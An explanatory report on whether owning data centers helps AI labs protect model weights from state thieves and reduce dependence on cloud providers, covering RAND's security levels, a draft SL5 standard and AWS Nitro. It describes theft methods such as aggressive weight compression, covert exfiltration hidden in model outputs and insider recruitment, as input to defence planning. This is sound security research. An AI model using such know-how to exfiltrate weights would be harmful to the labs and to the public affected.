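# Does owning data centers make AI labs more secure and less dependent on cloud providers?

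## What does it mean for an AI lab to own its data centers?

AI labs such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, need very large data centers to train their models and run them for customers. They have mostly rented the space and the machines. Their main suppliers are the hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies (chiefly Amazon, Google and Microsoft), which rent out computing from their own data centers. In early 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated who owns the world's AI chips and concluded that the two labs rented nearly everything they used, OpenAI mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google.

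Both labs have since signed up for sites that a developer builds specifically for them. In its prospectus, the document a company publishes before selling shares to the public, Anthropic said it expects such capacity to become a growing share of its computing investment, as Forlini reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026). People hope these sites will protect the models from theft, above all by a state attacker, meaning a well-resourced intelligence service, military, or group working for one. They also hope the sites will free the labs from cloud companies that both sell them computing and compete with them. Both hopes depend on what the lab controls at the site, which is usually much less than the word "own" suggests.

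### What there is to steal

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training. During training, the model makes a prediction or attempts a task, and a program measures the error and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. Repeating this over trillions of words takes months on tens of thousands of accelerators, the chips made for AI computing, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. The money spent on this computing, researchers' salaries and failed experiments goes into producing the files that contain the weights. At one byte per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

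Anyone who copies a model's weights can run the model, given enough accelerators to run it and code that matches its design. That code is small and comparatively easy to write or steal. The thief pays nothing for the original training and can train the copy further, for instance to stop it refusing dangerous requests. The weights don't contain the know-how for building the next model, so stealing them does not turn the thief into a frontier lab. But the lab may never notice the theft, because copying leaves the original in place, and nobody can recall the copy.

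Encryption protects model weights well on a disk or on a cable, but not when a chip uses them, because chips do arithmetic on unencrypted numbers. To produce each fragment of a word, an accelerator reads the weights it needs from its memory and multiplies them with the numbers that represent the text so far. Cryptographers know how to compute on encrypted numbers, but this is far too slow for a large model. The machine therefore decrypts the weights when it loads the model, and they ordinarily stay unencrypted in the accelerator's memory for as long as the model is running. Confidential computing, a set of hardware features that keep data encrypted and isolated from the machine's operator during processing, reduces the number of people and programs that can reach the unencrypted weights, but the weights must still be decrypted somewhere inside the chip.

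Every building where a lab runs its best model holds a usable copy of that model. The host, the company that operates the building and the machines, has physical access to the machines that hold the copy.

### The layers of a data center

A data center is a stack of things that different companies can hold, so "who owns it?" rarely has one answer.

The bottom layer of a data center is land and power. Whoever controls the site and its electricity supply decides when the data center opens, how far it can grow and, in a serious enough dispute, whether it keeps its power. Anthropic has started buying into this layer, committing $3.4 billion to 1.7 gigawatts of gas-fired generators, according to *Anthropic inks $3.4 billion deal for gas-powered data centers* (Hong, 2026). The next layer is the building. Whoever controls it chooses the construction contractors, locks and guards, and decides who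 can enter. A tenant who wants thicker walls or a separate cage for its machines has to get them written into the contract.

Accelerators and servers make up most of the cost of compute. Anthropic's prospectus, as Hong quotes it, describes data centers as "a smaller fraction of total compute costs", with longer lead times. The owner of the machines chooses which chips to buy and who gets the capacity when a contract ends. The machines also hold the unencrypted model weights, so physical access to them matters more than physical access to anything else on the site. The network consists of the cables between the machines and the lines that leave the building. Whoever controls it can cap how much data goes out, restrict where it goes, and detect when a terabyte is sent to an unusual destination.

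The daily operation layer includes replacing failed parts, running the cooling and answering alarms at night. The people who do this work have physical access to the machines, so each is a possible insider, a person with legitimate access to systems or buildings. Whoever controls this layer decides whether those people work for the lab, the host or a contractor.

Data center software runs in layers, with firmware on the circuit boards at the bottom, then the operating system and the programs that divide machines among customers, and the lab's own code for serving its model at the top. Whoever controls a lower layer can normally read or alter what runs above it. A cloud customer who "controls the software" usually controls only the top layer, and the host controls the layers below. Confidential computing is designed to prevent the host from using those layers to read or alter what the customer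 runs.

### From rental to ownership

In ordinary cloud rental, a lab runs its models on machines in the cloud company's data centers and controls only the upper layers of software. Anthropic's October 2025 contract with Google Cloud for up to one million TPUs is an example (Fierce Network, *What does Anthropic's $50B data center project mean for hyperscalers?*).

A cloud company can also dedicate a whole campus to one lab. Amazon Web Services did this for Anthropic with Project Rainier, an $11 billion campus that it opened in autumn 2025 (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Nearly half a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips were active there early on, according to Fierce Network. The lab gets machines that no other customer shares, and perhaps some say in the design, but Amazon still holds the same layers as in any other rental.

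Neoclouds are newer, smaller companies that specialize in building or renting out AI computing. CoreWeave, the largest according to Epoch AI, supplies OpenAI. Another, Nscale, won a multibillion-dollar deal with Anthropic before filing to go public in September 2026 (Deutscher, 2026, *Data center builder Nscale files for IPO after multibillion-dollar Anthropic deal*). At each layer, renting from a neocloud is much like renting from a hyperscaler, except that the neocloud often rents its building from another company. Neoclouds also differ commercially, because they typically have no frontier model of their own to favor.

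With a direct lease, the lab rents a building that has power and fills it with machines that it buys or leases separately. The industry calls such a property "land, power and shell". The biggest current case is OpenAI's planned campus in Pike County, Ohio. SB Energy (2026), a developer owned by the Japanese investor SoftBank, says it will build, own and operate the data center under a 20-year lease to OpenAI. OpenAI (2026) puts the computing capacity at about 8 gigawatts. Deutscher reported in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* (2026) that the 10 gigawatts in some headlines refers to the new energy infrastructure behind the campus, and that the first 800 megawatts of computing are not due until 2028.

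Full ownership is rare. Epoch AI found that xAI, which makes the Grok models, was the only major independent developer that owned most of the computing it used, before the rocket company SpaceX bought it. Even this case is uncertain, because Epoch AI assigns ownership informally and notes that outside investors share in some of xAI's data centers. SpaceX states in its prospectus, quoted by the software developer Willison (2026), that it now trains Grok 5 at its Colossus II site. It also rents capacity at Colossus and Colossus II to Anthropic, so the sites it owns serve as a rented cloud for another lab. Google DeepMind may come closest to full ownership, since it is part of a hyperscaler and presumably runs mostly on chips that its parent owns.

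The usual division of control looks like this, though individual contracts depart from it:

| Layer | Cloud rental | Dedicated cloud campus | Neocloud site | Direct lease | Full ownership |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land and power | Hyperscaler | Hyperscaler | Neocloud or its landlord | Landlord | Lab, often with a utility |
| Building | Hyperscaler | Hyperscaler | Neocloud or its landlord | Landlord, to the lab's specification | Lab |
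| Accelerators and servers | Hyperscaler | Hyperscaler, for one lab's use | Neocloud | Lab, as buyer or lessee | Lab |
| Network inside the site | Hyperscaler | Hyperscaler | Neocloud | Lab or its contractor | Lab |
| Daily operation | Hyperscaler | Hyperscaler | Neocloud | Landlord for the building; lab or contractor for the machines | Lab |
| Software | Hyperscaler below, lab on top | Hyperscaler below, lab on top | Neocloud below, lab on top | Lab, above the chip vendor's firmware | Lab, above the chip vendor's firmware |
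| Example | Google Cloud for Anthropic | Project Rainier for Anthropic | CoreWeave for OpenAI | Pike County for OpenAI | Colossus II for xAI |

### How loosely people say "own"

In November 2025 Anthropic announced "a $50 billion investment in American computing infrastructure", with data centers in Texas and New York that it was building alongside the neocloud Fluidstack. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Commits $50 Billion to Build AI Data Centers in US* (2025) describes the project as the first major build-out that the company "has taken on directly". Constellation Research's *Anthropic to spend $50 billion on AI infrastructure via Fluidstack partnership* says Anthropic is "building its own AI data centers".

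A year later, the prospectus described the arrangement more exactly. Under an approach it calls Anthropic Direct, Anthropic leases chips and places them in dedicated facilities that other companies operate on its behalf. The first of these facilities started running in 2026, and Anthropic names Fluidstack as a provider of development and operations services, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). The $482 million is what Anthropic spent on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and the $321.4 billion is for leases it had signed that had not yet begun.

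Lockwood, who keeps a list of Fluidstack's sites, cites a 245-megawatt deal between Fluidstack and the developer Hut 8 as part of the partnership with Anthropic. Another company, set up for the purpose, reportedly buys Google's TPUs and leases them to Anthropic for data centers in several states, including New York and Texas. The source for this is Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, an investor site's reconstruction and not the strongest evidence. If it is right, a single "Anthropic data center" can have one company holding the building, another running it and a third owning the chips, with Anthropic as the customer of all three.

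Ownership is clearer at a later set of sites. In August 2026 Anthropic, the Australian asset manager Macquarie and GIC, which manages Singapore's foreign reserves, announced a platform called Theseus Infrastructure. According to Macquarie (2026), Theseus will "develop, operate and lease" data centers to Anthropic, while Macquarie's funds and GIC own the platform and put up most of the equity. Dina (2026) concluded in *Anthropic is getting a fleet of data centres* that Anthropic will rent these sites and will not own, build or fund them.

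Two months earlier, the San Diego Sun's *Anthropic explores data center leases, report says* relayed a news report that Anthropic planned to "lease and operate its own data centers". But according to both the Theseus release and the prospectus, partners run the facilities. The plans may have differed by site or changed, but the discrepancy matters because security depends mostly on who operates the facilities.

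Constantin reported in *OpenAI hands its data centre and compute operation* (2026) that a $30 billion site in Georgia was the first that OpenAI designed and led itself, but this does not establish that OpenAI owns it. A workable definition of "own site" is a data center built for one lab, which the lab owns or leases and controls more directly than rented cloud capacity.

### Why labs say they want them

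Anthropic's best-known data center announcement does not give security as a motive. In November 2025, Anthropic said the Fluidstack sites had "a focus on maximizing efficiency for our workloads", praised Fluidstack for its speed, pointed to growing demand for Claude, and promised "cost-effective, capital-efficient approaches". The Theseus release also cites demand. Neither text mentions protecting model weights. This does not show that Anthropic was indifferent to theft, since a company has reasons to keep its defenses out of a press release, but the announcements are not evidence of a security program either.

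Anthropic wrote more about dependence in its prospectus, where the law requires a company to disclose its risks. In the passages Forlini quotes, it expects "long-term economic advantages" from Anthropic Direct and warns that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could "prioritize their own compute needs" and "gain insight" into its business that would inform their competitive strategies. The phrase about reducing dependence on competitors is Forlini's. Anthropic also wrote, in a passage quoted by Global Data Center Hub, that it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute". It hopes to run short of space less often by committing to buildings early, and to avoid paying for hardware it may not need by choosing chips later.

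Outsiders have been more willing to mention secrecy. Jack Gold, an analyst who spoke to Fierce Network, first listed control over costs, availability and customization, then added that labs would keep their model development confidential. That last point comes closest to a security motive, though keeping secrets from a cloud provider that is also a competitor differs from keeping them from a foreign intelligence service.

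There are two claims to test. The security claim is that a state attacker would find it harder to copy model weights from a lab's own site than from a hyperscaler's hardened environment. The independence claim is that a lab with its own site no longer has to accept whatever capacity, price and terms its partners offer.

A lab can have security without independence, or the reverse, because they depend on different layers of a data center. The risk of theft depends on who can touch or administer the machines that hold the unencrypted weights, and on how good those people are at defending them. Owning the land adds little protection. Independence depends on who can refuse, delay or reprice something the lab cannot get elsewhere, so control over land, power, chips and credit matters a great deal. A lab could keep its weights in a single locked-down hall at Amazon, where they would be very hard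 to steal, and still depend entirely on Amazon. If it instead spread its models over four clouds and a dozen leased buildings, no supplier could dictate terms to it, but there would be more copies to protect and more outsiders working near them. The Ohio lease already involves some of this tension, since it gives OpenAI a campus outside the hyperscalers' buildings but relies on Nvidia both to supply the chips and to back the lease.

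## What must a data center have to stop a state from stealing model weights?

Most people who discuss the theft of model weights use a scale of five security levels, SL1 to SL5, from the American research organization RAND. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) describes who might try to steal the weights, how they might do it, and what a company would need to stop them. Sella Nevo's team interviewed 32 experts for it, including 14 people at frontier AI companies and six government information security specialists.

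### RAND's attackers and security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* lists 38 attack vectors, or distinct methods that could bring a thief closer to the weights, in nine categories. Most of these methods have documented cases of real use.

| Category | Vectors | One example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code | 4 | Exploiting a "zero-day", a software flaw that the maker does not yet know about |
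| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into giving up a password |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Planting a backdoor in a login product |
| Bypassing the primary security system | 3 | Finding another, less protected copy of the weights |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Training an imitation on the model's answers |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Picking up electromagnetic signals that leak from the machines |
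| Unauthorized physical access | 7 | Breaking in with weapons |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Tampering with equipment that the lab buys |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing an employee, or getting an agent hired |

RAND lists more entries under physical access than under any other category. Its references include a 2007 news report of masked thieves storming a Chicago data center for at least the second time, which makes some of the entries sound less far-fetched for a commercial building. RAND also warns that heavy spending on one category does not make up for a gap in another. For example, a fortified building doesn't help much if a second copy of the weights sits on a badly protected server elsewhere.

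RAND sorts attackers into five classes, from amateurs to the most capable states. The same intelligence agency can fall into either of the top two classes, depending on the priority it gives an operation. A leading agency can run what RAND calls a standard operation more than 100 times a year. It reserves top-priority operations, with teams that do original research on a single target, for a handful of cases. The defense a lab needs therefore depends on how badly a state wants the model, as well as which state it is.

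RAND asked its experts to score, from 1 to 5, how feasible each attack method would be for each class of attacker against an average technology company. It then assigned each defense to the lowest security level whose attackers could use the method it counters. Eight of the 38 methods were feasible for states but not for the three weaker classes, so a company that prepares only for criminals may overlook them.

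| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Ordinary cloud services, access logs, a second factor at login |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centers, outside security tests |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Fewer people with access, narrow software interfaces, two independent layers of defense |
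| SL4 | Leading state agencies in most standard operations | Critical rules built into hardware, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The most capable states in most top-priority operations | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

At SL3, the lab assumes that the attacker is already inside, either as an employee or through an employee's account. It keeps the weights in only a few places and lets staff use them only through software that makes copying difficult. At SL4, the lab no longer relies on software alone to stop the attacker, because states stockpile zero-days. RAND recommends using hardware to limit how fast data can leave and to protect the monitoring logs, along with confidential computing. At SL5, the lab disconnects the stored weights from the outside world, supervises everyone who enters, and protects the weights as strictly as the US government protects its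 most sensitive intelligence. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would probably take help from the national security community.

These levels rest on expert judgment, and the experts disagreed most about states. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system would seriously slow down a top-priority operation. RAND describes its lists as benchmarks, not a compliance standard, so a site could have every measure listed under SL4 and still fail to stop an intelligence service. RAND also assumes a foreign state that works in secret. A lab whose own government is willing to act against it at home would have a much harder time protecting its weights.

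### A design for SL5

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026) has since turned the top level into requirements for buildings, machines and staff. It is a preliminary draft, version 0.1, written for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025. The task force wants labs to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to put SL5 in place within six months of deciding to. The acknowledgments list the security chiefs of OpenAI and of Fluidstack, the neocloud that works on Anthropic's sites, and Anthropic's deputy security chief, though being listed does not imply endorsement.

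They assume an attacker comparable to 1,000 people with skills years ahead of anything public, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. The attacker can also use access and infrastructure that a state has built up over decades. They assume the lab is close to automating its own AI research. Such a lab would get most of a model's value from using it internally, so it could accept restrictions that would ruin a business selling chatbot subscriptions.

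The most drastic restriction is an air gap, which means the network has no connection to the internet or any other outside network. Nobody outside the buildings can log in, even with a stolen password. The network can span several sites, including an office in San Francisco, if each site follows the same physical rules. Traffic between sites passes through two encryption devices in a row, from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic.

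States have crossed air gaps before. RAND lists this among its 38 methods and cites an investigation of the Dutch mole who aided the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran. An AI lab also has to bring in outside training data and code, which could carry an attack. Thiergart and colleagues want everything screened in a separate staging area first, but admit that the best available screening does not stop sophisticated attackers.

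The air gap also rules out serving the public, because a lab that sells access to a model over the internet has to keep a copy on a connected machine. In 2024, RAND considered it infeasible to defend such a machine against a determined and capable state with off-the-shelf products. It recommended developing special hardware for this purpose, so SL5 is still a research goal for the models that labs sell.

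Thiergart and colleagues place smaller networks, called weight enclaves, inside the isolated network. An enclave should contain only machines that need to read the weights directly, for instance to train the model, run it or study its internals. Each enclave has to fit inside one facility. It runs only code that the lab has tested and cryptographically signed, and nobody may write and run code in it interactively. Researchers work outside the enclave and send it requests. This stops a dishonest researcher, or a hacker who has taken over a researcher's computer, from simply opening the file of weights and copying it.

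### How slow the outgoing line has to be

Some data must still leave the enclave, because the model's answers have to reach the researchers. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want hardware that limits how fast data can leave. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data center, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes through the network, however sophisticated the attack.

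A model with two trillion weights, stored at one byte (eight bits) each, fills a file of 16 trillion bits. Over a line that carries 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second, copying the file takes 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours, so a thief could finish overnight. At 1 megabit (a million bits) per second, the same copy takes 16 million seconds, or about 185 days. Both figures assume that the thief has the whole line. If the thief can use only a tenth of the slower line, because the stolen data must be hidden among legitimate answers, the copy takes about five years.

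But a thief can settle for an imperfect copy. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) showed that an attacker can compress the weights much further than a company would for everyday use, because some extra training can repair the damage afterwards. They compressed a small model, with 1.5 billion weights, from 16 bits per weight to 1.15, and after the repair it lost only 1.6% in accuracy on a standard test of knowledge. They estimate that weights could be compressed 16 to 100 times, though the upper end relies more on extrapolation to larger models.

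They also give a simple formula for the risk of getting caught. If the defenders have a probability *p* of noticing the theft on any given day, the thief's chance of finishing a job that takes *T* days is (1 − *p*)^*T*. For the two-trillion-weight model on a line of 1 megabit per second, with an assumed 1% chance of detection per day, the results are:

| Compression from 16 bits per weight | Bits per weight | Time to copy | Chance of finishing unnoticed |
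|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times (the one-byte file above) | 8 | 185 days | 16% |
| 16 times | 1 | 23 days | 79% |
| 100 times | 0.16 | 3.7 days | 96% |

A bandwidth limit that seems safe for the file as stored on disk may therefore be far too high for a compressed copy. To make the most compressed copy take 185 days to transfer, the lab would have to limit the connection to 20 kilobits per second, slower than many 1990s modems.

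Thiergart and colleagues leave each lab to choose a limit based on the size of its model and the attackers it expects, and they list the right threshold as an open question. Data too large to send over the line has to be moved on encrypted disks under physical guard.

How much a limit on outgoing bandwidth hurts legitimate use depends on who uses the model. Brown and colleagues assume that an average user generates ten pages of 500 words a day. At roughly six bytes per word, 1 megabit per second could carry text for about 360,000 such users. That is plenty for a lab's own researchers but far too little for a popular chatbot, even without images or video. RAND's experts argued heatedly over this measure. Some called it incredibly useful and cheap, while others called it ineffective and ruinous to legitimate use. Both groups could be right about different customers. Compression can also help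 the defender, since text compresses more easily than weights do. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* proposes that the best models send out only very short answers, which a weaker model outside turns into full text.

A cap on outgoing data works better if it is also hard for a thief to hide stolen data in the model's answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking the answers for hidden data, and aims to make a covert theft take days or years instead of minutes or hours.

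### Walls, signals and people

Limiting how much data can leave over the network doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a portable drive. Thiergart and colleagues take their building rules from Intelligence Community Directive 705, the US standard for rooms in which agencies handle secret intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous barrier, including where pipes and cables pass through. Windows are allowed only where a safety code requires them. People enter through a small chamber with two interlocking doors, which prevents anyone from slipping in behind someone else. Motion sensors cover the interior, and guards must respond to an alarm within five or 15 minutes, depending on how the site stores its secrets. These rules make it harder to break in, plant a listening device or walk in with a borrowed badge.

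Electronic equipment gives off faint radio signals and makes small ripples in its power supply, and someone with a sensitive receiver can sometimes use these to work out what data it is processing. To prevent this, Thiergart and colleagues want metal shielding around the secure area, separate treatment of its power supply, and shielded racks for the machines that hold the weights. The racks should weaken signals by 100 decibels, which cuts their power by a factor of ten billion.

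Stealing a terabyte this way would be slow. An encryption key is a much better target because it is typically only 256 bits long, and anyone who has both the key and an encrypted copy of the weights has the model. RAND cites a laboratory experiment in which a key was stolen from a computer's electromagnetic emissions. FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (February 2026) says that current data center standards rarely require enough protection of this kind outside classified settings. Thiergart and colleagues are themselves unsure whether the racks need the full 100 decibels.

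The staffing rules are designed for a state that will try to recruit an insider. Two people with the lab's highest internal clearance must be present in the secure area at all times, and anyone without that clearance, including a supplier's repair technician, needs a cleared escort for the whole visit. Escorting technicians would be a considerable burden in a building with tens of thousands of accelerators, where parts fail constantly. The most sensitive operations on the weights also need two people's approval, so an attacker who bribes, blackmails or plants one person still needs another.

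Vetting is supposed to make it hard for a state to recruit even one employee. Every employee fills in a disclosure form modeled on the one the US government uses for security clearances. For the most sensitive jobs, investigators also interview candidates and their references, and the lab repeats its checks every 13 months and restricts what these employees may do after they leave. Employees at the middle levels and above must report their foreign contacts.

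### Chips and suppliers

Even with all of these measures, the weights are unencrypted inside the accelerator while the model runs. Thiergart and colleagues want the chip to block the server from reading its protected memory, accept only signed code, and encrypt what it sends to neighboring chips. It should also use attestation to prove that it is genuine and runs the expected firmware. Sensors should detect physical tampering, and the chip might then erase its secrets. These features would block an attacker who controls the server, taps a cable between two chips, or opens the chip itself.

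Current products are not secure enough to stop a state from stealing model weights. Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend partly on the server's main processor to isolate their memory, and makers of commercial accelerators do not promise that their products will withstand physical attacks. Signing each piece of code is not enough either, because an attacker may be able to combine permitted operations to leak the weights. Thiergart and colleagues point to research designs that might prevent this, but nobody has shown that they work for everything a lab needs to do.

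Someone can also alter a chip's design during manufacturing to install a backdoor that defeats every defense described so far. Under the draft, labs would keep an inventory of suppliers, extend security terms to subcontractors, test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery, and inspect critical parts with methods such as X-rays. These checks should catch counterfeits and crude tampering, but testing a sample is less effective against a state that has altered only a few machines. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* adds that AI data centers depend on some components made in China, and recommends that governments identify those components and move their production elsewhere.

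### What cannot wait until the building is finished

Thiergart and colleagues concentrated on measures that take years to prepare and left most routine controls to later versions. The building is the clearest example, because a builder can make a continuous enclosure, route pipes through it safely and install shielding while the walls are going up, but doing the same around thousands of running machines would be expensive and might require shutting them down. The power supply, the protected channels for cables and the space for each enclave should also be in the original drawings. A training run has to take place inside an enclave, so a lab that wants to train its largest models at SL5 needs an enclave as large as its training cluster.

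Manufacturers have to design memory isolation and tamper protection into an accelerator before fabrication. A lab that asks for these features after the chips arrive will have to wait for another generation, perhaps for several years. Staffing also takes time, because the lab has to build a vetting operation before it can clear enough people to run a site around the clock.

Much of the rest can be added to an existing building. A lab can introduce signed code, two-person approval and stricter monitoring, and can probably add encryption devices and a cap on outgoing data if the network has few enough exits. These measures would make many buildings safer but would not bring them to SL5.

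OpenAI's leased campus in Ohio will be built in the same years that the task force hopes to make SL5 possible, so any such features would have to go into its plans early. It is unclear how much older buildings could be modified. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo wants the US government to study whether existing facilities can be converted, and to build small pilot sites that can run models but not train them from scratch. These sites could house a model that was found to be dangerous only after training. Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars, and thinks that even one highly secure AI data center is unlikely without government support.

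### What the designers have not solved

The most serious doubts concern vetting. A company can check public records and interview references, but it cannot investigate people as a government can. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) judges commercial background checks insufficient against states that recruit insiders or place their own people through deceptive remote hiring. Thiergart and colleagues largely agree, describing their scheme as the best approximation a private company can manage and asking whether SL5 will require classified contracts, shared intelligence or new laws. Privacy law in California and Illinois may also limit how closely a lab can monitor its staff. The two-person rule reduces the danger from a single bad hire, but an intelligence service could, given time, place two agents.

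Labs increasingly want to train one model across several sites, but Thiergart and colleagues are not certain that any long-distance line is safe from a state, even with several encryption devices on it. Their design forbids direct network connections between enclaves and sends large transfers by disk. In ordinary training, the machines repeatedly exchange gradients, the numbers used to adjust each weight. With one byte per weight, a single full exchange for the two-trillion-weight model would be as large as the stolen file in the example above, so a limit on transfer speed that was strict enough to stop the theft would also stop the training. They speculate that sites might exchange gradients once a day on physical disks during some kinds of training. If that doesn't work, a lab may have to choose between SL5 and training across several sites.

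It is also unclear who would certify the result. The draft lets a lab's own security chief approve the building, but raises the question of whether this gives any real assurance compared with government approval. No complete official standard exists. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a July draft from the US standards agency NIST, covers only the computing environment and leaves the perimeter, the building, the power and cooling controls, the supply chain and the staff to a related project.

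### What levels labs reach today

Public evidence about labs' defenses is thin, and much of it comes from the labs. The firmest statement is about SL5, the top of the scale, which RAND wrote in 2024 was not achievable. Nevo's later essay says that no existing facility or plan can both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against a top-priority state operation. The 2026 draft does not contradict this, since the task force is still trying to make SL5 possible by the end of the decade.

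For lower security levels, the main evidence is the safety frameworks in which companies say what they will do once their models reach certain capabilities. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a December review, quotes Google DeepMind's framework, which recommends SL2 for models that could help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation. SL2 does not cover insiders or organized crime, let alone states. Google DeepMind recommends SL4 for models that could automate AI research, but stresses that the whole field would have to adopt it. The company says it follows RAND's security goals but not RAND's specific measures, so outsiders cannot use RAND's list to check what "SL2" means in the company's buildings. Nevo found that OpenAI's framework, as it stood in 2025, did not commit to any concrete measure or benchmark, even for models that would significantly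 raise the risk of biological or chemical terrorism.

These documents are poor evidence of a company's actual defenses. A company may have better security than it has promised, and it has good reasons not to publish the details. It may also fall short of its own plan without outsiders finding out.

RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing news reports about Meta and the French company Mistral. But several national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the major state operations they knew of had never become public. A lab that has seen no sign of a theft may have kept attackers out or failed to notice them.

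## How well do hyperscalers protect what they host?

When a lab rents its machines, the host has to stop many of the 38 attack methods on RAND's list. Hyperscalers publish a lot about how they try to do this. State attackers have broken into one of them, Microsoft, more than once, and a US government board investigated one of the break-ins in detail.

### What size buys

A custom security chip costs about as much to design for a thousand servers as for a million, so a hyperscaler can afford security engineering that a lab with a few sites probably cannot. The hyperscaler can write its own firmware instead of accepting whatever a supplier ships. It can also install a fix on every machine itself, without waiting for thousands of customers to act on a warning.

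Hyperscalers also have long experience of state attacks. In 2009, hackers from China broke into Google and more than two dozen other companies. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private experts that investigated major hacks for the US government, described the hackers' aims in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The hackers wanted to find the source code of login systems, the engineers who worked on it, and the places where companies kept their cryptographic keys.

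Google rebuilt its login system in response. Where possible, it now replaces its keys automatically and records each new credential in a database, so a forged credential has no matching entry. Amazon Web Services (AWS) has customers sign each request with a narrowly limited key, so a thief who intercepts one request cannot use it to authorize a different action.

Outsiders inspect hyperscalers too. AWS describes continuous audits and certifications in *Nitro System security in context*, and the US government authorizes cloud services for federal agencies through a program called FedRAMP. But these checks have limits. After the 2023 break-in at Microsoft, the Cyber Safety Review Board asked the government to update FedRAMP and to allow special reviews of authorized services after serious incidents.

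### How AWS shuts out its own administrators

On an ordinary shared server, a program called a hypervisor divides the machine into several virtual machines, one or more for each customer. An administrator who can log in at the hypervisor's level can usually read the memory of all the virtual machines, and so can a state that recruits the administrator or steals their password.

AWS removed this login from its servers with a platform called Nitro, which underlies every type of virtual server it has introduced since the start of 2018. Networking, storage and overall control run on cards that Amazon designed, separate from the main circuit board (AWS, 2024). The hypervisor is deliberately small. A security chip checks the firmware when the machine starts and protects it from unauthorized changes. According to Wilson (2026), in *Overview of the AWS Nitro System*, the hypervisor has no command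 line or remote login for an administrator to use.

Administrators maintain the servers by sending commands from a fixed list. AWS states that none of these commands gives even the most privileged staff access to customer data. *Bewertung der Sicherheitsaussagen bezüglich der AWS Nitro System APIs* (Redford and Kuan, 2023), by two consultants at the British security firm NCC Group, describes the process. The administrator receives a digital token that works only for particular machines and soon expires. The server checks the administrator's authority again before it acts, and the system logs every request, including refused ones. Quotas limit how many machines one person can affect. The servers run only software that AWS has tested and signed, and there is no emergency override.

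In exchange, AWS accepted that a dishonest administrator could still do damage. Redford and Kuan compare that damage to a minor hardware failure, in which some machines go down but nobody reads the data on them. AWS also wrote the restrictions into its service terms, so a lab would have a contract claim if an AWS operator somehow reached its data, although the claim wouldn't make the data secret again.

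### What the NCC Group review covered

AWS hired NCC Group in late 2022 to assess seven claims about Nitro. Four are that AWS employees cannot log in to the servers, use administrative commands to reach customer content, read content in a server's storage or on encrypted disks, or read encrypted traffic on the network. The other three are that administrative commands always require authorization, that the system always logs them, and that the servers run only tested and signed software.

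Redford and Kuan interviewed senior Nitro engineers, including the lead developer, and read internal design documents. They concluded that the design fully supports all seven claims. The sentence AWS quotes from their report begins "As a matter of design", which is an important qualification because they did no hands-on testing. They wrote that NCC Group could not guarantee that the real system matches the design or that what AWS told them was accurate.

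The review also did not cover the hypervisor, the firmware, the Nitro cards and the software on them, the security of the buildings, or physical attacks on the hardware. A state attacker who found no login to steal would probably try these next. The review is good evidence that AWS did not design a way in for its own staff, but it gives little evidence on whether a skilled attacker could find a bug in the code or tamper with a machine.

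AWS has since strengthened one of the parts the consultants left out. In 2026 it introduced the Nitro Isolation Engine, a small program that keeps virtual machines apart. According to Wilson, 330,000 lines of machine-checked proof show, among other things, that information cannot flow between virtual machines without authorization. InfoQ (2026) reported that servers with Amazon's Graviton5 processor were the first in a major public cloud to have this kind of proven isolation. AWS acknowledges that the proofs depend on the hardware and the compiler, which turns source code into machine instructions, working correctly.

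This is impressive engineering, but it helps an AI lab less than it helps most customers. Graviton5 is a general-purpose processor, not an accelerator. Keeping customers apart also matters less on a dedicated campus like Project Rainier.

### Does the protection reach the accelerators?

AWSInsider (2024) quotes AWS as saying that no Amazon employee has a mechanism to reach data that customers send to an accelerator. The statement covers Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia chips and several types of GPU server. Amazon also lists model weights among the things that infrastructure operators must be unable to access. None of the seven claims in the NCC Group review mentions accelerators, so for this protection a lab relies mostly on Amazon's word and its contract with the company.

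Encryption would give stronger protection, but AWS promises always-encrypted memory only for servers with certain Amazon, AMD and Intel main processors. It makes no similar promise for the accelerator's memory, which holds the weights, so the defense against someone who opens the machine is the security of the building. Staff must pass two-factor authentication at least twice to reach the data center floor, employees escort every visitor, and AWS logs and audits its employees' entries, but the SL5 draft calls for considerably more than this.

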